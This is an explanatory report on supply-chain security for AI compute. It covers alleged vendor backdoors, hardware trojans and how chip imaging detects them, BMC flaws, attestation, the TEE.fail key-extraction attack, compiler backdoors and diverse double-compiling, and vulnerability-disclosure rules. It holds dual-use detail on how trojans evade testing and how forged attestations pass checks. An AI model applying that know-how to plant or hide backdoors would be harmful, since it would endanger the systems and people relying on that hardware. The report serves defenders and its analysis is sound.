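American officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical evidence. Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks that July because of American sanctions, not because anyone had found a backdoor. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think it could vouch for products built with replacements.

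### Supermicro, the case without a specimen

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a Chinese military unit had got factories to add tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, a Californian company. Each chip supposedly gave the attackers a way in through the board's BMC. Bloomberg said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people, whom it did not name, had confirmed parts of the story.

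Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. Apple said it was not under a gag order and suggested that Bloomberg's sources had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious chips. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security expert quoted in the article, said he was uneasy because its account closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter.

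Bloomberg stood by the story and expanded it in February 2021, saying it had spoken to more than 50 people. In the new article, a former senior FBI official spoke on the record about Supermicro as an example of supply-chain risk. The article also described other incidents, such as the Pentagon reportedly finding hidden code in its servers' startup software. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations.

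The attack is technically possible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant that altered a Supermicro BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from memory. His demonstration makes the story less far-fetched, but it is not evidence that the attack happened.

The strongest argument against Bloomberg's account is that no one has publicly produced an implanted board. If such boards had reached almost 30 companies, hundreds of engineers could have examined them, and some would probably have turned up on the second-hand market. Anyone who found one could have photographed the chip, X-rayed it and recorded what it did. A smaller operation is easier to believe, with a few altered boards that a government quickly seized and classified. Bloomberg's sources may also have known about real firmware attacks and misunderstood how they worked. But the original story remains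 unproven, and after eight years its main claim is probably wrong.

### Undocumented radios in power equipment

A newer dispute concerns the power supply. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert the output of solar panels and batteries into the current that buildings use, and data centres rely on inverters and batteries for backup power. Someone who could connect to a hidden radio might be able to bypass the owner's firewall and switch the equipment off.

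An ordinary explanation is that manufacturers fit radios for remote maintenance, or use one circuit board for several products and don't list the parts a particular product doesn't need. The US Department of Energy acknowledged that such functions might not be malicious, but said buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy objected to what it called a distortion of national security. That September, Reuters reported that the US Federal Highway Administration had warned about similar radios in solar-powered roadside equipment.

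Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Outsiders have no published technical analysis to check, as with China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip. But this dispute should be easier to resolve than the one over Supermicro, because anyone with a suspect inverter can open it, identify the radio, and record whether it transmits and to whom.

### Which evidence settled the question?

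| Evidence | Where it was decisive or nearly so | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by the organisation responsible | GEA-1 and TEA1 | Absent in the other cases |
| The design itself | TEA1, where a visible step discards most of the key | TEA3 and the Apple registers, where odd features have plausible innocent explanations |
| Comparison with random designs | GEA-1, where none of a million came close | Hard to apply to ordinary software, which nobody generates at random |
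| Specifications and manuals | GEA-1's export requirement pointed to intent; Contec's manual pointed away from it | The Apple registers, for which no public documents exist |
| Use in a real attack | None | The Apple registers: it proved that attackers knew of them, not why Apple built them |
| Long inspection of source code | None | Huawei, because evaluators struggled to match the code to the shipped product |
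| Number of suspicious features | None | Huawei, without a comparable count for other manufacturers |
| Anonymous sources | None | Supermicro and the power equipment |
| Denials by the accused company | None | Apple, Huawei and Supermicro, since guilty and innocent companies would both deny it |

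## Can a buyer verify its chips, servers and firmware?

Disputes over suspicious equipment usually begin after customers have installed it. Before installation, a buyer can verify a good deal about open-source software, less about firmware, and almost nothing about the silicon in a modern accelerator.

### How small can a hardware trojan be?

A chip's transistors work because the factory adds traces of other elements, known as dopants, to the silicon. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only the dopants, leaving the wiring and visible shapes unchanged. The paper's main example was the random number generator in a line of Intel processors. In the altered design, the output depended on only 32 random bits, so an attacker could try all 4.3 billion possibilities and recover any encryption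 key generated from it. The output still passed a standard set of tests for randomness.

A trojan can also stay inactive until a signal triggers it. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured a processor with a trojan that needs as little as one added logic gate, on a chip with many thousands. A program written to trigger it gains full control of the processor. None of the ordinary test programs they ran triggered it.

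Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off that attackers normally face. A trojan with an elaborate trigger is unlikely to go off during testing, but it needs more circuitry, which an inspector might see. Dopant changes are nearly invisible but leave little room for a trigger, so testing is more likely to expose them. The 2016 trojan largely avoids this trade-off because it measures stored electric charge, an analogue quantity, instead of counting events with hundreds of digital gates.

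These are laboratory demonstrations. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that every known hardware trojan came from academic research, and no confirmed case in a commercial chip seems to have become public since. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such trojans are rare, because hardly anyone can find one.

### Photographing the silicon

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the best public test of whether inspectors could find a hidden change to a chip. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres (nm) down to 28 nm, where a smaller number means a newer generation with finer features.

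Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the design files instead. This created ten differences between each chip and its file. Some were extra cells (small standard blocks of logic) and others were cells of the wrong type. The blue team, which did not know where the differences were, ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

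| Generation | Cells | Added cells caught | Replaced cells caught | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team caught 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to recheck each one. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

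The red team made its changes at random, which a real attacker would not do. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better method and caught every planted change. But they found that each factory's catalogue of cells includes pairs that have different functions and look almost identical in the images. At 28 nm, their method could not tell five pairs apart. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

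To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, Dorschel and colleagues prepared a 28 nm design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and swapped two cells. In the altered design, which they did not manufacture, every program runs with full privileges.

The remedy, telling the design software to avoid the nine troublesome cell types, made the chip only 0.013% larger. But only the chip's designer can apply it, and only before manufacture.

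### Why this doesn't work for an AI accelerator yet

The comparison needs a design file that the inspector trusts, but accelerator makers do not normally give customers their chip layouts, which are among their most valuable secrets. Even with the file, a buyer could not rule out a trojan, because both imaging studies assume that the design is sound and that any tampering happens at the factory or in transit. If one of the designer's engineers added the trojan to the design, or the designer's government had it added, the chip would match the file.

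An inspector could instead start from the human-readable code that describes what the chip should do, which is easier to review than a layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against such code as an open research problem.

Inspection also destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods, which leave it intact, have either needed a particle accelerator or produced images that were too coarse. A buyer can therefore inspect only a sample. If the factory altered the masks, the stencils from which it prints every chip, a single sample might be enough. If someone slipped a few altered chips into the order, the buyer would need luck. When a share p of the chips is altered and the buyer inspects n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is:

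1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one altered chip. Raising that chance to 95% requires inspecting 298 chips, or about $9 million worth of accelerators at $30,000 each.

Large chips also take a long time to photograph. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same pace would need about three and a half years. Microscopes built for chip imaging are faster, but the H100's features are much finer than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink.

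*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal dopant changes, which Becker and colleagues had thought extremely difficult to detect by inspection. Looking for them would add to the inspector's work, because it requires photographing a different layer, which takes up to 16 times as many images.

Electrical tests are much cheaper and leave the chip intact. An engineer can compare a suspect chip's power use or timing with that of a chip known to be clean, but Becker and colleagues question where the clean chip would come from. Designers can also try to leave attackers no room in the layout to insert a Trojan (malicious circuitry). *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even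 the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

A chipmaker or a well-funded government laboratory might be able to inspect an accelerator properly, but for now an AI developer has to trust the companies that designed and made its chips.

### Boards and component lists

A server board is much easier to inspect than a chip, because its parts are visible and inspecting it does not destroy it. A buyer can photograph and X-ray a board, then compare it with the maker's drawings or with boards bought through another channel. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

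Comparing boards should catch a chip that someone added in transit. It is less useful if the factory put the same chip on every board, because then all the boards match and the inspector has to know what each part is for. The inspector also learns nothing about the code stored in the parts.

A bill of materials is a supplier's list of what is in its product. Buyers of solar inverters would have learned about the undocumented radios from a hardware list, if the manufacturers had listed them. A software list names the libraries and outside firmware in a product, and would show that several server brands share AMI's management firmware. Such lists are easy for a buyer to request and very useful when somebody announces a flaw. But the supplier writes them, and even an accurate list doesn't show whether the parts are safe. In March 2024, an accurate list for an affected Linux system would have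 given the correct name and version number of XZ Utils without showing that this version contained a backdoor.

### The flaw in AMI's management controller

The AMI flaw that attackers used to take over servers is CVE-2024-54085. The security company Eclypsium found it and described it in March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. Anyone who could reach a server's BMC over the network could create an administrator account without knowing a password. They could then replace the firmware, make the server restart endlessly, or possibly damage it physically by raising the voltage. They might also reach other BMCs on the same management network.

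Eclypsium gave CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's baseboard management controller (BMC) products, the maximum severity rating of 10. Eclypsium sells firmware security and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the rating has some justification. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* confirms that the flaw lets an attacker bypass the login remotely, and that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 25 June 2025. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, no BMC flaw had been on that list before. SecurityWeek reported that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices, including some made by Nvidia.

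A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) runs separately from its operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove an intruder from the BMC. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole cloud server could leave altered BMC firmware on it for the next customer. An AI developer that rents servers therefore depends on the cloud company to clean the BMC between customers.

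AMI sent a patch for the flaw to the server makers, each of which had to build it into its own firmware update. Operators then had to take servers out of service to install the update. A patch for a similar flaw in 2023 had worked, but this flaw appeared afterwards. Eclypsium could not determine whether the earlier fix was incomplete or someone had changed another part of the code.

That history is consistent with either a bugdoor or an honest mistake, and no public evidence shows that anyone planted the flaw. Either way, the vulnerable firmware was AMI's genuine product, so a check for genuine firmware would have accepted it.

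### Secure boot and attestation, step by step

Secure boot is the usual check on firmware. It works as a chain:

1. When the device gets power, it first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. The chip also holds the manufacturer's public key, or a fingerprint of it.
2. That program reads the first piece of changeable firmware and checks its signature against the key.
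3. If the signature is valid, the device runs the firmware, which checks the next piece in the same way. If it is not, the device stops or loads a backup copy.

Well-designed devices also refuse old versions, since an attacker could otherwise install a genuine release with a known flaw.

Secure boot protects the device but gives the owner no evidence. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the device is running:

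1. As the device starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of code before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the code changes at all.
2. The root of trust stores these hashes where later software can add to the record but not rewrite it.
3. The owner's checking server sends the device a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The root of trust signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that belongs to that device alone.
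5. The checking server confirms that the manufacturer issued the key, verifies the signature, and compares the hashes with the expected values.

Both checks are cheap once the hardware supports them, and an operator can run them on every server instead of a sample. They are good at detecting firmware altered in transit or after a break-in. They assume that the root of trust behaves as specified, that nobody has copied the device's key, and that the expected values are correct. They also mostly cover what the device loaded when it started. For example, an intruder who used the AMI flaw only to create an account would not have changed the firmware's hash.

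### Attestation and the compromised vendor

The expected values normally come from the firmware vendor. Attestation therefore proves that a device is running code the vendor signed, but it cannot rule out that someone compromised the vendor or compelled it to sign.

SolarWinds signed its backdoored update with its own key, so attestation would have reported the update as genuine. Similarly, if a government ordered a server maker to prepare special firmware for one customer, the maker would sign it as usual and add its hash to the expected values, so the customer's servers would pass every check.

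A buyer can narrow this gap by checking that it gets the same firmware as other customers. This is possible if the vendor publishes the hash of every release in a log that it can add to but not edit. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs some of its AI features. An iPhone sends data to a server only after verifying that the server is running software listed in a public log. A secret version for one target would either be missing from the log, so the iPhone would reject the server, or be listed there for researchers to examine. A log doesn't protect against a backdoor in the release that every customer gets, unless somebody examines that release and finds it.

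Some buyers can avoid relying on the vendor for some of their firmware. OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that a large operator can compile and sign itself, if the server maker lets the operator install its own key. The operator then has to maintain the code and must still trust the chip it runs on. Accelerators are less flexible, because the manufacturer keeps the key that signs their firmware.

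### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside an isolated area of the processor, also relies on attestation. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes confidential computing as promising privacy and correct computation to people who upload data to servers they do not control. A developer can check a server's attestation and send its model weights only if the check passes.

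Nvidia introduced the feature for accelerators with the H100. Data travels encrypted between the isolated area of the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory. Blackwell, the next generation, can also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

The protection has gaps even against software attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the main processor to verify code and isolate memory, so a failure in that processor also exposes the accelerator. They also warn that current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Researchers have shown how to protect an accelerator without relying on the main processor, but their 2024 system, Ascend-CC, was only a research design.

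A threat model is a maker's statement of which attackers its product should withstand, and commercial threat models exclude physical attack. Intel, AMD and Nvidia design mainly against hostile software, not against people with physical access to the server, who might include the cloud company's technicians or agents of the state where the data centre is located.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that such people could record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type, by placing a device between the two. The equipment for their attack, TEE.fail, cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

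According to SC Media, the attack works because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic. The same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical hashes, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

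The attackers also used the stolen keys against Nvidia's system. They ran an AI workload without protection, and it still passed the checks meant to prove it was protected. They did not need to break the GPU's encryption because they had already broken the processor it relied on. Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were out of scope, and neither planned a fix. Changing how existing processors encrypt memory would require new hardware.

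This may matter little to a developer that owns its servers and guards the building, since an attacker has to get inside and open a machine. The problem is more serious for a developer that rents servers abroad, because it cannot keep the host away from the hardware, and a host with one stolen key could produce convincing attestations for unprotected servers. Confidential computing is still worth using there because it stops remote intruders and ordinary administrators, but it shouldn't be the only protection for the weights against a host state.

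### The SL5 draft's acceptance tests

Thiergart and colleagues ask buyers to confirm three things by testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The table adds what each test could miss.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try to read the accelerator's protected memory from its server | The routes that the testers tried are closed | An undocumented route, like the hidden registers in Apple's chips |
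| Request an attestation and verify it | The device has a recognised key and its signature is valid | A copied key, or a subverted root of trust that signs false statements |
| Try to load unsigned firmware | The device rejects it | Firmware signed with a second, secret key, or by the maker under orders |

These tests are worth running because competent engineers can do them without destroying anything, and they would expose a security feature that does not work as advertised or that the factory left switched off. But they check only whether known features work and do not look for a hidden access path around them. According to the draft itself, someone able to modify a chip during manufacture could bypass all its other protections.

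The draft also recommends that buyers write the security features into their contracts and raise them during chip design, because features such as a separate store for keys have to be included before production starts. A developer that orders tens of thousands of accelerators may have enough influence to get these features, but a small one will have to accept what the maker sells.

### Rebuilding software from its source

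Software is the only layer where a buyer can sometimes repeat the manufacturer's work. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the machine code that computers run. Customers of open-source software can read the source code, but they usually download the machine code, and somebody could have tampered with that before they downloaded it.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Most software does not start out that way, because compilers record the time, folder names and other details that vary between computers. Once the developers have removed these differences, several people can independently build the program and publish its hash. If their hashes match that of the official download, an attacker could have tampered with the download only by compromising all of their builds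 in the same way.

Building a program independently from its source code and comparing the result with the shipped version is a strong check against tampering during the build. In the SolarWinds case, an independent build from the stored source would have produced a different program from the one the company shipped. SolarWinds' customers could not have run this check because they did not have the source. The inspectors of Huawei's code had the source but still struggled to match it to the products on sale.

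A reproducible build can still contain a backdoor if its source code does. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from its release package would have reproduced the backdoor. To catch it by rebuilding, they would have had to build from the public repository instead and notice that the results differed. That comparison would not reveal a bugdoor (a deliberate vulnerability disguised as a mistake) in the repository itself, because both builds would contain it.

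A buyer can rebuild much of the free software in a training cluster from source, though this takes engineering time. Debian, a major version of Linux, has made the large majority of its packages reproducible. The accelerator's software is harder to rebuild. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but that part loads a large piece of closed firmware onto the GPU, and most of Nvidia's AI libraries are also closed.

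### Can the compiler be trusted?

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, pointed out a deeper problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program that somebody compiled, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson described how an attacker could use this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
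2. The attacker makes another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it, and restores the original source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but each new compiler still inherits the backdoor from the one that built it. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write. Reproducible builds do not help if everybody uses the same infected compiler, because everybody then gets the same infected result.

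David A. Wheeler, an American software-security researcher, popularised a test for this attack called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source. Write C(X, s) for the program that compiler X produces from source code s. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source and T the unrelated compiler. A compiler that builds itself should reproduce itself, so C(A, s) = A. The tester then does the following:

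1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: A₁ = C(T, s).
2. Compile the same source with the result: A₂ = C(A₁, s).
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

A₁ and A contain different machine code because T and A translate source code differently. But if A faithfully implements s, both programs do what s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same source, and A₂ should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A₂ will lack it and the two files will differ.

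T can have other flaws as long as it has no backdoor that recognises this particular compiler, which is a fairly safe assumption if T is old, obscure or made by a rival. The tester can reduce the risk further by repeating the test with other compilers. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including GCC, which has compiled much of the world's Linux software.

The test takes little effort for an open-source compiler that builds reproducibly, but it requires a trustworthy computer to run on. It shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. Outsiders cannot run the test on the tool that produces the final machine instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia does not publish the tool's source code.

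### Open roots of trust

Every check on firmware depends on the root of trust, so some companies have published designs for it. Google and the British non-profit company lowRISC announced OpenTitan, an open-source design for a complete root-of-trust chip, in 2019. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is a block that chipmakers can build into their own processors and accelerators. Anyone can read both designs, test them in simulation and report flaws.

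An open design is an improvement over a closed one, for which the customer has only the maker's description. Many engineers from competing companies study the same block, and anyone adding a deliberate weakness would have to get it past all of them. The published change history would also help investigators work out who had added it.

Publishing a chip's design cannot prove that the chip in the server matches it. Factories keep their detailed cell layouts confidential, so even a complete public design does not give an inspector the file that the imaging studies relied on. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex, the same open-source core in which Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells to remove every privilege check. The swap did not change Ibex's code, so reading the code would not have revealed it.

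Caliptra also covers only a small part of an accelerator. It can measure the firmware and sign the result, but the rest of the chip stays closed, and the chipmaker decides how to connect Caliptra to it. A hidden path elsewhere in the chip could reach the model's weights without involving Caliptra. The factory, or whoever loads the device's secret at the end of production, might also keep a copy and later use it to impersonate the device.

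An open design also does not change who signs the firmware. A chipmaker that builds Caliptra into its accelerator normally holds the signing key. If a government compels the chipmaker to sign altered firmware, Caliptra will measure that firmware correctly and the signature will verify.

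## Who is told when a flaw or a secret demand comes to light?

Buyers can verify little of an accelerator themselves, so they depend on others to find and report its flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can usually choose whom to tell, but some laws require that a government be among the first told. A company that receives a secret demand is often forbidden to tell its customers.

### How coordinated disclosure works

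The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and keeps the details secret until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a vendor could ignore the report indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

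Anyone who hears about a flaw before it is patched may be able to exploit it. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that could let one program read another's data. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had warned some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Those customers had to prepare fixes, but warning them first meant that China's government could have learned of the flaws before the US government did. No public evidence shows that this happened.

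AI developers now help decide which organisations get early access to tools for finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks and grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

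### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government that finds or buys a flaw can get it fixed or use it for spying. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Agencies send a secretariat run by the NSA flaws that are new and not publicly known. Other agencies then have five working days to claim an interest. If they cannot agree on what to do, a board votes. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

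The charter groups the criteria under four headings:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to American companies if people learned that the government had known.
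- **International relations:** how other countries would react.

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart, of RAND, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using public bug reports, put the figure at 15 to 20%. At a constant yearly rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years would be about 25% on the first estimate and at least 56% on the second. Automated bug-finding has presumably raised the rate since then, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

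EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers without their users doing anything. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. They told the company only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry, which used the tool, struck on 12 May and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that did billions of dollars of damage.

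WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of two months to install it, though some would probably have ignored it anyway.

The NSA does report some flaws, and in 2020 it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about one that let attackers forge the signatures on Windows software. But outsiders cannot judge how well the government decides which flaws to disclose. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023. Agencies had already reviewed ten of those flaws in earlier years, and had presumably decided then to keep them secret. The government did not publish the number it withheld.

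An agreement with the seller can keep a flaw out of the process. The FBI said in 2016 that it could not submit the method it had used on the San Bernardino iPhone because it had bought the use of it without the technical details.

### China's 48-hour rule

The VEP covers flaws that the government already knows about. Under a Chinese regulation in force since September 2021, makers of network products, including hardware and software, must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, usually long before a patch exists. The regulation also bars anyone from disclosing an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Its stated purpose is to get flaws fixed quickly and stop people from hoarding or selling them.

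Critics fear that Chinese intelligence will exploit the reports first. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with a national response centre whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that spies can get the reports. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and attributed this partly to the rule. This is weaker evidence that they exploit the reports, because the hackers could have improved for other reasons, and nobody seems to have publicly traced an attack to a particular report.

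The ministry has also shown that it expects to be told of flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the library. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

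Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team, which normally passes them to teams in other countries where the product is available. The duty covers products already on the market, so it should apply to the makers of most servers and accelerators in European data centres.

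The rule is meant to warn defenders in every member state while an attack is still going on. In a 2023 open letter, more than 50 security experts objected that dozens of government bodies would learn about unpatched flaws. They warned that governments could use the flaws for surveillance and that hackers could steal the list of flaws. Their worry is reasonable, since several EU governments have used commercial spyware that depends on unpatched flaws. But the rule is less than three months old, and there is no public evidence that anyone has misused a report.

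The European rule also gives a spy less information than the Chinese one. It covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and national teams can delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. China's rule covers every flaw a vendor learns about, including those no attacker has found.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about flaws that no single vendor could patch. Anthropic had published its earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the AES cipher. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day. Publishing the attacks put nobody at risk because neither affected a system in use.

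The later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on now. The episode became public in about a week:

- **30 November.** Anthropic published papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to resist quantum computers). It had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. The attack in the papers was theoretical, and the secret findings turned out to be separate.
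- **2 December.** The NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption, and urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. In a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade.
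- **3 December.** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.
- **5 December.** The two companies issued a joint statement of their own.

In that statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and moved up their plans to upgrade their own systems to the first half of 2027.

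The companies and the American agencies agree that the findings exist. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, as HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays from the Financial Times. He also confirmed that it was different from Anthropic's published work, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are because the details remain secret.

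The reported request to pause comes from anonymous sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Times account, in which the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. By 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this, and their statement the next day did not mention a request.

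Reports differ on whether the companies complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off since October, that Google nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) treats the joint statement as apparent confirmation that tests were continuing. These accounts may be compatible, since a company could keep measuring what its models can do while pausing work on particular attacks.

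### Should the companies have waited?

The case for delaying disclosure is unusually strong when the flaw is in the mathematics of an encryption method. A vendor can patch a program in days, but replacing a type of encryption across the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method during that time. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the work, which is a reason to do less of it as well as to keep it secret.

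The delay is more serious for chips. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. If attackers learned to forge the signature that an accelerator's Secure Boot checks, the owner might have to replace the accelerator. Nobody has said publicly whether the new weaknesses affect such signatures.

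Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) accepts that researchers should sometimes withhold a dangerous result, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, argues that people come to trust encryption when open attempts to break it fail, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic made the same argument in their joint statement.

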